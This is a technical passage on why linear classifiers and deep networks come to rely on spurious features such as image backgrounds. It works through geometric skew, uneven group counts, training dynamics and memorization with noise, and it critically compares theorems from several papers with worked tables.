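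Nagarajan and colleagues point out in their talk that a common remedy, training on extra copies of the minority examples, leaves the geometric problem in place. A copy adds no new constraint. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) instead adjusts the network's outputs within the loss, and reports a smaller geometric skew on coloured digits and Waterbirds, measured by the margins of the trained networks.

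### From linear classifiers to deep networks

The theorem compares norms at a fixed margin, and deep networks have no well-defined equivalent. Nagarajan and colleagues instead measured how far the weights move from their starting values before the network fits its training set. For a simple network on the digits, this distance grew with the number of examples. For a ResNet on CIFAR10, it levelled off when they used the Adam optimizer and reduced the step size during training, but grew when they used plain stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size. They attribute the levelling-off to the shrinking steps. That is plausible, but it means the growth in deep networks depends partly on the training method.

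They then used the geometric argument to explain failures that do not look like spurious correlations. In one experiment, a ResNet learned to tell cats from dogs in tinted photographs. Each photograph had an empty red channel and the same picture in the green and blue channels. Bluish photographs had 95% of the brightness in blue and 5% in green, and greenish ones had the reverse. About 20 of the 18,000 training photographs were greenish, and they were chosen regardless of the animal, so the tint carried no information about the label. Yet accuracy fell by roughly 20 percentage points or more when all the test photographs were greenish.

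To find the spurious feature, Nagarajan and colleagues considered the sum and the difference of the two channels. The sum is the same picture under either tint, so it is invariant. Blue minus green is 0.9 times the picture in a bluish photograph and $-0.9$ times the picture in a greenish one. If some weighting of the pixels separates cats from dogs, applying it to the difference classifies bluish photographs correctly and greenish ones incorrectly. The resulting prediction agrees with the label in about 99.9% of the training set, so the minority group is tiny and the geometric skew is presumably large.

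The failure was weaker when 10% of the training photographs were greenish. Nagarajan and colleagues note that a tint does harm only when the minority is much smaller than an ordinary colour correlation requires. They attribute this to the scale $B$. Cats and dogs are hard to separate, so the spurious signal in the difference is faint, and the theorem's lower bound then needs a smaller $\kappa$.

But a more mundane explanation is that the network saw almost no photographs with a bright green channel and so did not learn to use that channel well. In a similar experiment, networks trained on digits that were brighter in one channel did badly when the digits appeared only in the other. Networks trained on equally bright channels, or on both kinds of imbalance, were more robust. Both explanations predict these results, so the experiment does not show which is right.

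The brightened line from the previous section offers somewhat better evidence. Nagarajan and colleagues treat the whole channel, picture plus line, as the spurious feature. Because the channel predicts the label on its own, the minority group is empty, $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ is zero, and a wide-margin classifier should use the channel. This explains why blanking out the picture in that channel removed the failure. The ResNet was vulnerable even though the channel held only a faint copy of the picture. Random noise in the channel did not cause a comparable failure. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that noise, unlike a line, does not align with the learned weights.

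None of these results is a direct application of the theorem. Picture plus line is not a two-valued feature, nor is it independent of the shape. In the experiments with tinted photographs and class-coloured lines, the groups also differ in size, which can itself push gradient descent towards the spurious feature. The theorem makes the geometric reading reasonable, and the blanked-channel control supports it in one case, but we do not know how much of a ResNet's error comes from geometric skew. For some tasks, the theorem's quantities do not exist. In the task that LaBonte and Muthukumar study, the label depends on whether two invariant inputs have the same sign. No linear classifier on those two inputs can reproduce that label, so there is no $w_{\text{all}}$.

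### Are the skews necessary?

Besides geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues identify statistical skew, the effect of unequal group sizes on training that stops after a finite time. They argue that when neither skew is present, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on an easy-to-learn task does not rely on the spurious feature, so the skews are necessary as well as sufficient for failure. The upper bound supports necessity for the max-margin classifier, because the spurious weight must be zero at $\kappa = 1$. Whether a skew is sufficient depends on its size, since a small skew may cause no errors and the lower bound is positive only for a large one.

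Outside the five conditions, skew is not necessary for failure. In the earlier example with inputs $x_{\text{inv}}$ and $x_{\text{inv}} + x_{\text{sp}}$, the max-margin classifier fails even when the two groups are equally large and have identical shapes, so that the background has neither kind of skew. Nagarajan and colleagues can bring this case back under their theorem by calling the sum itself the spurious feature, as they do with the brightened line. But this makes the claim harder to refute, because after almost any failure someone could look for a combination of inputs that has the required skew.

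Deep networks may fail even when the data has no skews and the task is close to an easy one. Nagarajan and colleagues took 5,000 CIFAR10 images and made ten copies of each, adding a different coloured line pattern to each copy. Every pattern then appeared equally often with every class and with the same pictures, so the data had no geometric or statistical skew. A ResNet trained on these images was still not completely robust to changes in the lines. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect other causes, specific to how neural networks learn their features.

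## Uneven counts: why finite training leaves spurious weight

The max-margin classifier gives no weight to the background in the four-point dataset, but a classifier that stops training earlier does give it some. Majority examples outnumber minority ones, an imbalance called statistical skew, and this pushes gradient descent towards the spurious feature early in training. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 2,048 examples drawn from the four points and tracked the background's share of the total weight. The share was larger at higher agreement rates, and even after long training it seemed to have levelled off above zero.

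### The exact path for four points

The path has an exact formula if we set $B = 1$, start both weights at zero, take infinitely small steps and replace the logistic loss with the exponential loss $e^{-y f(x)}$. Time $t$ is then the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Let $m_{\text{maj}} = w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}}$ be the margin of every majority example and $m_{\text{min}} = w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}}$ that of every minority example. When $B = 1$, the inputs $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, so an update from one group does not change the other group's margin:

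$$\frac{dm_{\text{maj}}}{dt} = 2p\,e^{-m_{\text{maj}}}, \qquad \frac{dm_{\text{min}}}{dt} = 2(1-p)\,e^{-m_{\text{min}}}.$$

The solutions are

$$m_{\text{maj}} = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad m_{\text{min}} = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t).$$

The shape weight is half the sum of the two margins and the background weight is half their difference. For $p = 0.9$ this gives:

| Time $t$ | Majority margin | Minority margin | Shape weight | Background weight | Ratio of background to shape |
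|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.94 | 1.10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 5.20 | 3.04 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 7.50 | 5.30 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1 million | 14.40 | 12.21 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| 5.8 billion | 23.07 | 20.87 | 21.97 | 1.10 | 0.05 |

Reaching $t = 1{,}000$ takes a million steps at the step size of 0.001 that Nagarajan and colleagues used. The logistic loss gives almost the same ratio at that point, 0.173 instead of 0.171.

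In the first step, all examples contribute equally to the gradient. The shape always agrees with the label and the background agrees nine times in ten, so the background weight grows at $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ times the rate of the shape weight. Later, the majority examples have larger margins and each contributes less. The background weight stops growing when nine majority examples together contribute only as much as one minority example, which requires the majority margin to be larger by $\ln 9 = 2.20$. The two margins differ by twice the background weight, so that weight levels off at 1.10. For an agreement rate $p$, the background weight approaches $\tfrac12 \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is also the weight that would minimize the exponential loss if the background were the only input.

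Nagarajan and colleagues describe the early updates as absorbing the correlation, and suggest that later gradients may eventually remove it but take exponentially long. In this example the later gradients never reduce the background weight. It matters less over time only because the shape weight keeps growing, like $\ln t$. The time needed to reach a given ratio of background weight to shape weight is therefore extremely sensitive to the agreement rate $p$. The ratio falls to 0.05 at a time of about 68,000 if $p = 0.75$, but only at about $5 \times 10^{20}$ if $p = 0.99$.

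### The general theorem

Theorem 2 of Nagarajan and colleagues extends this to any easy-to-learn task in which the majority and minority groups contain the same shapes in the same proportions. That condition removes the geometric skew, so the max-margin classifier ignores the background. For the exponential loss and infinitely small steps from a zero start, the theorem bounds the background's contribution to the output relative to the shape's:

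$$\Omega\left(\frac{\ln\frac{1+p}{1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}}}{\ln t}\right) \le \frac{B\,w_{\text{sp}}(t)}{|w_{\text{inv}}(t)\cdot x_{\text{inv}}|} \le O\left(\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}\right).$$

The symbols $\Omega$ and $O$ mean that the bounds hold up to constant factors once $t$ is large. At $p = 0.5$ both bounds are zero.

The proof starts from the rate at which the background weight changes:

$$\frac{dw_{\text{sp}}}{dt} = B\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-y\,w_{\text{inv}}\cdot x_{\text{inv}}}\right]\left(p\,e^{-B w_{\text{sp}}} - (1-p)\,e^{B w_{\text{sp}}}\right).$$

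The average $\mathbb{E}$ over the training shapes is always positive, so the sign of the bracket determines whether the weight rises or falls. The bracket reaches zero at $B w_{\text{sp}} = \tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and a weight that starts at zero can never pass that value. The shape's output grows like $\ln t$, a rate that Nagarajan and colleagues take from the limit theorem of Soudry and colleagues. Dividing the limit on the weight by this output gives the upper bound.

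The bounds are loose. With the constants from the proof, they place the four-point ratio at $p = 0.9$ and $t = 1{,}000$ between 0.017 and 0.32, and the exact value is 0.17. The equation above gives a sharper result. The loss falls no faster than $1/t$, and the sum of $1/t$ over time grows without bound, so the background weight doesn't level off below its ceiling. In every dataset the theorem covers, $B w_{\text{sp}}$ eventually approaches $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, as it does with four points.

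### When the leftover weight causes errors

In the four-point dataset, the leftover weight causes errors only if a test animal has a stronger background or a weaker shape than those in training. With the weights at $t = 1{,}000$, the classifier mislabels a cow with the usual shape as a camel only if the background reaches about $-5.8$, nearly six times the training strength. It misclassifies a cow on ordinary sand only if the shape signal is below 0.17 of the training value. This classifier is fairly robust, but at $p = 0.999$ and the same $t$, the threshold for the shape signal rises to 0.75 of the training value. Photographs of new animals probably include many with shape signals that weak.

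A strong background can also cause temporary errors on the training set. For general $B$, the minority margin initially changes at the rate $1 - (2p-1)B^2$, which is negative when $p = 0.9$ and $B = 2$. With these values, the minority examples are misclassified until their margin becomes positive at about $t = 3$. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives similar behaviour in a simplified model of early training. In that model, the growth of the majority's margin always slows, whereas the growth of the minority's margin can speed up if the spurious feature is strong enough.

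### Changing the counts and nothing else

Most real datasets have both skews. To isolate the effect of the counts, Nagarajan and colleagues built pairs of datasets with the same distinct images. For the digits, they made two copies of each of 30,000 images and added a second channel whose brightness agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. These 60,000 images were the control set. The second set also included 270,000 repeats of majority images, for a total of 330,000 and a majority-to-minority ratio of 10 to 1. The repeats leave the max-margin classifier unchanged.

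For CIFAR10 they began with the balanced set of 5,000 photographs and ten line patterns described earlier. They added 405,000 repeats of the photographs whose pattern matched their class. (The paper gives the resulting ratio as 10 to 1, but the counts are 410,000 matching and 45,000 not matching, or about 9 to 1.)

In both tasks, the network trained with the repeats was less robust than the control when the spurious feature's strength or its agreement with the label changed at test time. Nagarajan and colleagues plot the accuracies but do not state the size of the differences, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its importance.

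If both digit networks made the same number of passes through their data, the one with repeats took 5.5 times as many steps. These extra steps are unlikely to explain the result, because according to the linear theory they should have reduced the network's reliance on the spurious channel. The CIFAR10 effect might be smaller in a network that had learned the objects well. The networks tested had only 5,000 distinct photographs to learn from and recognized new objects poorly, so a modest weight on the lines could change many predictions.

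Nagarajan and colleagues tested a linear classifier on two training sets of 500 cases from the obesity survey. Each set had equal numbers of distinct people in the two groups, but majority cases were repeated until they made up 75% of one set and 85% of the other. Training ran for 10,000 passes, far more than the classifier needed to fit every case. The weight on public transport approached its final value near zero very slowly, and more slowly in the set with the 85% majority.

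### Early alignment and large steps

Recent work on logistic regression suggests that finite training can bring the weights close to the max-margin direction much sooner than a rate of $1/\ln t$ implies. As described earlier, Bao proved that the weights roughly align with this direction early in training. In Bao's simulations, the cosine of the angle between the weights and the max-margin direction reached 0.999 within 115 to 195 steps.

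Those datasets had no majority pulling the weights in a different direction. In the four-point dataset with $p = 0.9$, reaching the same cosine requires a ratio of 0.045, which takes until about $t = 8 \times 10^{10}$. The proof doesn't give a useful bound here either, because all four points lie equally close to the max-margin boundary, the exceptional case in which Bao's general guarantee is weakest. Its upper bound on the angle is at least 45 degrees, and the first step from zero already gives a smaller angle for any $p$ below 1. Bao also proved a matching lower bound on how long the early alignment takes when steps are small.

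*Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that a large step size of $1/\epsilon$ brings the loss down to $\epsilon$ in a number of steps that grows only like a power of $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. The loss may oscillate before it falls steadily. In *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) analysed these oscillations for two-dimensional data as movements perpendicular to the max-margin direction. In the four-point dataset, this perpendicular direction is that of the background weight. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) obtains fast convergence without relying on such instability.

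These results concern the loss, and a low loss does not imply a low spurious weight. For the four points with $p = 0.9$, the logistic loss and a step size of 100, the first step moves the weights from zero to $(50, 40)$. The majority margin is then 90 and the minority margin 10, so the loss is already about 0.000005 and the gradients nearly vanish. After a million steps, the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight is still 0.69. With a step size of 0.1, the ratio falls to 0.10 after a million steps, although the loss is about 2,000 times higher than with the larger step size. Bao leaves open how large steps affect the alignment in general, but in this case they make it much worse.

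Nagarajan and colleagues suggest weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because it greatly speeds up convergence. However, the weights then converge to the minimum of the penalized loss, where the background still has nonzero weight. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ added to the exponential loss, the four-point ratio settles at 0.19 for $\lambda = 0.001$ and at 0.09 for $\lambda = 0.000001$. These values are close to the ratios that training without a penalty reaches at $t = 1/\lambda$. The penalty must therefore be extremely small to make the spurious weight negligible.

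The resemblance between penalties and stopping times is fairly general. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that penalized and early-stopped solutions differ in direction by at most 45 degrees and in norm by a limited factor. Its main result is that longer training is not always a cure. When the labels are noisy and the model has enough parameters to fit them anyway, a well-chosen early stop gives accurate probabilities, while training to the limit makes the expected logistic loss on new data infinite. Many real datasets have label noise, although easy-to-learn tasks do not.

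### Telling counts from geometry

The example with uneven shapes from the previous section lets us compare the two skews directly. Multiplied by the label, its majority examples are at $(1, 2)$ and its minority examples are at $(4, -2)$. These two vectors are also perpendicular, so the same method gives an exact solution. The table shows the ratio of background weight to shape weight, first with a 90% majority and then after reweighting the groups to count equally in the loss.

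| Dataset | Start | $t = 10$ | $t = 1{,}000$ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four points, 90% majority | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Four points, groups weighted equally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven shapes, 90% majority | 1.23 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Uneven shapes, groups weighted equally | 0 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Reweighting solves the problem completely for the four points, as Nagarajan and colleagues predict for data with statistical skew alone. With uneven shapes, it only postpones the problem. The classifier ignores the background at first but relies on it more as training continues, and from about $t = 5$ it misclassifies an indistinct animal on the wrong background. Longer training therefore slowly reduces the reliance that comes from the counts but restores the reliance that comes from the geometry.

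The limits in the table do not depend on the weighting. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves the same for a broad class of methods that weight training examples, including methods that change the weights during training, as long as the weights converge. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) finds that fixed weights do not change the $1/\ln t$ rate for linear classifiers either, though they may speed up training over a finite number of steps. This is compatible with the second row of the table, because a general rate allows for datasets in which the error is zero. The limit can depend on the weights if the loss has a heavier tail, as *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows.

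Discarding majority examples, unlike reweighting, can reduce both skews, but it leaves a smaller training set. LaBonte and Muthukumar expect a network trained this way to learn the spurious feature more slowly at first.

Experiments on real data show a similar reversal during long training. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that when networks were fine-tuned with the rarer examples repeated or given more weight, worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on. This happened on CelebA and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, and stopping at the right time largely prevented it. The growth of spurious weight in the last row of the table would produce such a pattern, but the paper proposes instead that the network trains on the few examples in the smallest group so often that it overfits to them.

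## Memorizing the exceptions with noise

Any photograph of a cow on sand has details that no other photograph has, such as a patch of glare or random variation in the pixels. A classifier with enough adjustable weights can use these details to label that photograph correctly while relying on the background for all the others. Memorizing the photograph in this way does not help the classifier label new photographs of cows on sand. The worked examples so far left out such noise. With noise included, relying on the background and memorizing the exceptions can be the easiest way to fit the training set.

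### Larger models and minority errors

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes and measured each model's error on each group. For CelebA, they varied the width of an image network from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they computed between 1 and 10,000 random features from the output of a fixed network and trained a linear classifier on them. In both cases they weighted the groups equally in the loss.

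| Dataset | Best small model | Its worst-group training error | Its worst-group test error | Worst-group test error of models that fit all the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Larger models nevertheless had lower average error. Without the weighting, worst-group error was high at every size.

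In Sagawa and colleagues' explanation of this pattern, a small model cannot memorize the minority examples, and the weighting increases the loss from errors on them, so the model has to learn something that works for both groups. A large model can get every training example right by memorizing some of them, and its implicit bias determines which ones.

They tested this explanation on 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of them in the majority group, with a clear background signal and a very noisy shape signal. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the worst-group error of large models levelled off at around 55%. Large models did better than small ones when they either removed the background signal or made the groups equal in size.

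### What memorization costs

To analyse the effect, Sagawa and colleagues added noise features to a linear model. Let $a$ be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. The input has three parts:

$$x_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{sp}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{sp}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right).$$

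The last part is a list of $N$ independent random numbers whose squares sum to about $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights therefore raises that example's margin and barely affects the others. If shape and background leave an example's margin short by $m$, making up the difference with its noise vector adds $m^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared norm of the weights.

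Their theorem applies when at least 2,000 of every 2,001 training examples are in the majority group, the minority group has at least 100 examples, the background has almost no noise, $\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$ is at least 1, and the noise variance satisfies $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \le n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of majority examples. Under these conditions, for large enough $N$, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. If there are no noise features, the background has no noise, and $\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 = 1$, the classifier that minimizes the weighted loss has a worst-group error below 1/4 as the training set grows.

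The conditions require more than 200,000 training examples, but a smaller case shows the mechanism. Suppose there are 950 majority and 50 minority examples, the background is exact, $\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 = 1$, and $N$ is very large. The table gives the smallest squared norm each kind of classifier needs to give every example a margin of 1, both for this set and for a balanced set of 100 examples.

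| Features used besides noise | 950 majority, 50 minority | 50 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 191 | 100 |
| Shape only | 463 | 47 |
| Both | 138 | 47 |

A classifier that uses the background has to memorize mainly the 50 exceptions. One that uses only the shape has to correct every example in which the shape is indistinct or misleading, and their number grows with the size of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues prove bounds of this form, one proportional to the size of the minority and the other to the total number of examples. In the unbalanced set, the minimum-norm classifier has a shape weight of 0.46 and a background weight of 0.84, and it misclassifies about 80% of new minority examples. In the balanced set, its background weight is zero and its error is 16%, the lowest possible with a shape feature this noisy.

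Because the shape is noisy, the background carries extra information about the label, as in the oldest explanation of spurious features. Weighting the groups equally removes that information, so the best predictor for the weighted data ignores the background. The failure still persists because the weighting does not change the max-margin solution.

The noise in the shape still matters because it raises the norm needed to fit the examples with the shape. If the shape determined the label exactly, a shape weight of 1 would fit all 1,000 examples with a squared norm of 1, far below 191. For memorization to compete with a perfect feature, the noise has to be much stronger relative to the shape.

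### When the invariant feature is perfect

Puli and colleagues studied such a case with the input $x = (Bz, y, \delta)$, where $z$ is the background, which agrees with the label with probability $p$. The invariant feature is the label $y$ itself, and the noise $\delta$ consists of $d-2$ independent standard normal numbers. The squared length of the noise is about $d$, so memorizing one example takes smaller weights as the dimension grows.

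A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples with $d = 300$, $B = 10$ and $p = 0.9$ fitted the training set perfectly, with a loss of around $10^{-9}$. Its accuracy was below 40% on a test set with the agreement rate reversed to 0.1. It was right on about 90% of new majority examples and 30% of new minority ones. A network with one hidden layer of 200 units, trained on 3,000 examples with $d = 100$, also did worse than chance.

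Their Theorem 1 concerns the max-margin classifier for $n$ training examples, $k$ of them in the minority. It states that there are constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $N_0$ such that, if

$$n > N_0, \qquad k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1 k \ln(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k},$$

then $B w_{\text{sp}} > w_{\text{inv}}$ with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$. The background then contributes more to the output than the invariant feature does. For a new minority example the two have opposite signs and the noise is as likely to help as to hurt, so accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%.

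The proof constructs a classifier that ignores the invariant feature. Its noise weights are proportional to the sum of the minority's noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. Each minority example gains margin from its own noise vector in proportion to $d$. A majority example's noise is unrelated to the sum, so its margin changes by a random amount that grows only like $\sqrt{d}$ for a fixed $k$. With $k = 20$ and $d = 800$, the gain is about 800 units and the typical random change is about 126. The proof then shows that this classifier has a smaller norm than any classifier that relies at least as much on the invariant feature as on the background.

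A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Let the invariant feature contribute $a$ to each margin (from here on, $a$ is this contribution and not the background) and let the background contribute $1-a$ to each majority margin. Every majority example then has a margin of 1. For minority examples the background counts against the label, so their margin is $a - (1-a) = 2a - 1$, and the noise must supply the remaining $2(1-a)$. The squared norm is approximately

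$$a^2 + (1-a)^2\left(\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}\right).$$

For $k = 20$, $d = 800$ and $B = 10$, the last bracket is $0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11$. The best value of $a$ is $0.11/1.11$, or about 0.1, and the squared norm is also about 0.1, compared with 1 for the invariant feature alone. The classifier therefore gets about nine tenths of each majority margin from the background and memorizes the 20 exceptions, although a perfect feature is available.

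This estimate ignores the cross terms, the products of one example's noise with another's. These products disturb the majority's margins and make the minority examples interfere with one another. The estimate also ignores that the majority's noise could be used to restore margins the cross terms have lowered.

Nagarajan and colleagues' definitions count such noise as part of $x_{\text{inv}}$ because its distribution never changes, so the ease of memorizing a small group is one source of geometric skew. Puli and colleagues object that a positive spurious weight does not by itself imply poor accuracy, and give an example with such a weight and 100% test accuracy. Their theorem separates the noise from the invariant feature, which lets them identify when minority accuracy falls below chance.

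### Is overparameterization necessary?

Sagawa and colleagues' theorem attributes the failure to a model with far more weights than training examples. Puli and colleagues disagree. Their Corollary 1 sets $d = \tau n$ with $\tau$ below 1, so that the classifier has fewer weights than there are examples. The background still dominates if

$$k < n \cdot \min\left(\frac{1}{10}, \frac{\tau}{C_1\ln(3n)}\right).$$

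The corollary is mathematically valid, but the constant $C_1$ in the proof is about 5.6 million, so even with a single exception the corollary would apply only to training sets of more than 100 million examples. It also does not cover the run with $d = 300$.

Including the cross terms gives a more practical answer. Let $s$ be the length of the noise weights, $m_i$ the margin that example $i$ lacks after the contributions of the two features, and $g_i$ an independent standard normal number. For Gaussian noise with $n$ and $d$ both large, noise weights that supply every missing margin exist approximately when

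$$d\,s^2 \ge \sum_i \max(0,\ m_i + s\,g_i)^2.$$

Dropping the $s\,g_i$ terms gives the rough formula. The next table shows the max-margin solution under this condition for 1,000 training examples and $B = 10$.

| Minority examples $k$ | Dimension $d$ | Contribution of invariant feature | Contribution of background | Accuracy on new minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 800 | 0.15 | 1.12 | Under 1% |
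| 100 | 800 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 45% |
| 100 | 300 | 0.99 | 0.09 | Over 99% |

The first two rows have fewer weights than examples, so Puli and colleagues seem to be right that overparameterization is unnecessary, even for datasets of ordinary size. The size of $d$ relative to the number of exceptions matters more. Some noise is essential, because without it the task reduces to the four-point dataset, in which the max-margin classifier ignores the background.

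The last row uses the settings of their main run, where minority accuracy was only about 30%, so the calculation suggests that this run was still far from the max-margin classifier despite its tiny loss. Slow convergence or an optimizer with a different implicit bias probably explains the result better than Theorem 1.

Another of their runs fits the calculation well. It used $d = 800$ and a very small penalty on the weights, which should bring training closer to the max-margin solution. Accuracy on the same reversed test set was about 50%, higher than without the penalty, and the second row implies 51%.

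### Classifiers other than max-margin

Perhaps some other method could fit the training data without using the background. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved that in some settings none can. They consider data from two environments, such as two hospitals, with inputs

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c + y\theta\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

The direction $\mu_c$ carries the invariant signal and $\mu_s$ the spurious one. The number $\theta$ is 1 in the first environment and has another value in the second. The learner knows which environment each example came from. The robust error is the highest error over all values of $\theta$ from $-1$ to 1.

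Their theorem takes any two sample sizes above 65 and any required margin that is not too large, provided that the second $\theta$ is not too negative. It then shows that there are signal strengths and a dimension with these properties:

- A certain two-stage method has a robust error as low as desired, with probability at least 99%.
- Some classifiers separate the training data with the required margin.
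- If the two signal directions are random, any classifier that a learner finds and that separates the data with this margin has a robust error of at least 1/2, with probability at least 99%.

A classifier based on $\mu_c$ alone would also separate the training data, but the learner cannot distinguish it from the many others that do.

In high dimensions, only weights built from the training examples have a useful effect on new examples. Giving every training example a positive margin requires a certain total weight on the examples from the first environment. The noise in those examples largely averages out, but they all contain $\mu_s$, so the spurious signal accumulates. If $\theta$ is 0 in the second environment, the examples from that environment do not cancel it.

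The two-stage method first multiplies each example by its label and averages the results within each environment, which gives one classifier per environment. It then uses separate data to choose only the two weights that combine these classifiers, such that positive examples have the same average score in both environments. When $\theta$ is 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, this constraint pushes the first classifier's weight towards zero. The combined classifier does not have to fit every training example.

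In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, Wald and colleagues tried five methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features. The methods helped in low dimensions, but as the dimension grew, they fit the training data perfectly and their robust accuracy approached that of standard training. On Waterbirds, a penalty for equalizing one kind of error across backgrounds stopped working at about 1,000 random features, where the classifier began to fit all the training data. With the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the gap by 20% on average at every size.

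This is a strong result about fitting the training data, but it is limited as an account of spurious features in practice because it proves only that bad settings exist, and some of them require the spurious signal to be much stronger than the invariant one. Puli and colleagues also point out that in both Wald and colleagues' model and Sagawa and colleagues' model, the spurious feature provides information about the label that the invariant feature does not.

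| Theorem | Invariant feature | Dimension | Classifiers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Too noisy to fit the data alone | Far above the number of examples | Max-margin |
| Puli and colleagues | Equal to the label | Far above the number of exceptions | Max-margin |
| Wald and colleagues | Noisy, but able to fit the data | Far above the number of examples | Any that fits the data with some margin |

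### Is memorization the main cause?

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, argue that spurious correlations lead to poor generalization when combined with memorization, but not always by themselves. In their simulation, the background agreed with the label 90% of the time and was scaled up by a factor of 5. Without noise features, the classifier used the background first, then shifted to the invariant feature to fit the exceptions, and became accurate on new minority examples. When noise features were added, the classifier used them to memorize the exceptions, which left the loss too small to push it towards the invariant feature.

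Their theorem for linear classifiers shows the same contrast. Predictions on new examples come to match the label when there are no noise features, but they come to match the background when there are noise features and the background is strong enough. The theorem requires $d$ to be much larger than $\ln n$, which looks too weak, because if $d$ is far below the number of exceptions, there are not enough weights to memorize them all. The result presumably needs a condition like the one in Puli and colleagues' theorem.

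The broader claim is also too strong for the linear models in earlier sections, because memorization is only one of several ways a model can come to rely on a spurious feature. With uneven shapes, the max-margin classifier relied on the background even though the data had no noise features. With uneven counts, stopping training early was enough to cause this reliance.

Bayat and colleagues looked for memorization in a real network by estimating how much training on each Waterbirds example affected the network's prediction for that example. A large effect suggests memorization, because the network would have done worse on the example without training on it. The estimates were higher for minority groups, as the theory predicts.

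They then changed the training objective by adding to the network's outputs for each example the log probabilities predicted by a model that had not trained on that example. This raises the loss on examples the other model gets wrong, so the network keeps learning from them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA without any group labels, and the memorization estimates fell. A method that used the same kind of held-out predictions only to sort examples into groups reached 88.1% and 89.1%. The gains therefore show that held-out predictions help find exceptions, but they don't isolate memorization as the cause.

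Memorization can also be harmless. In a regression task with noisy labels, Bayat and colleagues gave the model weak noise features. The model learned the true curve and used the noise features only to fit the random errors in the labels, so its predictions for new inputs stayed close to the curve. When the noise features were ten times as strong, the model learned the curve only partly and memorized much of the rest.

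### Discarding majority examples

If models rely on the background because exceptions are few relative to the majority, discarding majority examples should help. Sagawa and colleagues removed examples at random until all groups were as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. When trained on these balanced sets, larger models had lower worst-group and average errors. On CelebA, a large model reached a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best small model trained on all the data with weighting.

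Discarding data can also weaken the classifier's reliance on the invariant feature. In Puli and colleagues' task with $d = 800$ and 20 minority examples, keeping only 20 majority examples reduces the background weight to zero, but memorizing all 40 examples becomes so easy that the classifier barely uses the invariant feature either. Its accuracy is about 59% in both groups according to the calculation with cross terms, compared with nearly 100% on the majority and under 1% on the minority before any data was discarded. Discarding data worked on CelebA, presumably because the balanced set was still large and the network could detect hair colour well.

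Mor and Carmon studied the same trade-off for rare classes in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025). Suppose a rare class has $N_r$ examples, a common class has $N_c$, and both have signal strength $s$. In very high dimensions, the max-margin classifier without a constant term misclassifies the rare class with a probability of about

$$Q\left(\frac{s\sqrt{N_r}}{\sqrt{1 + N_c/N_r}}\right),$$

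where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number exceeds $t$. With $s = 0.5$, 25 rare examples and 2,500 common ones, the error is 40%. Keeping only 25 common examples lowers it to 4%. The noise of the common examples had swamped the signal of the rare ones in the weights.

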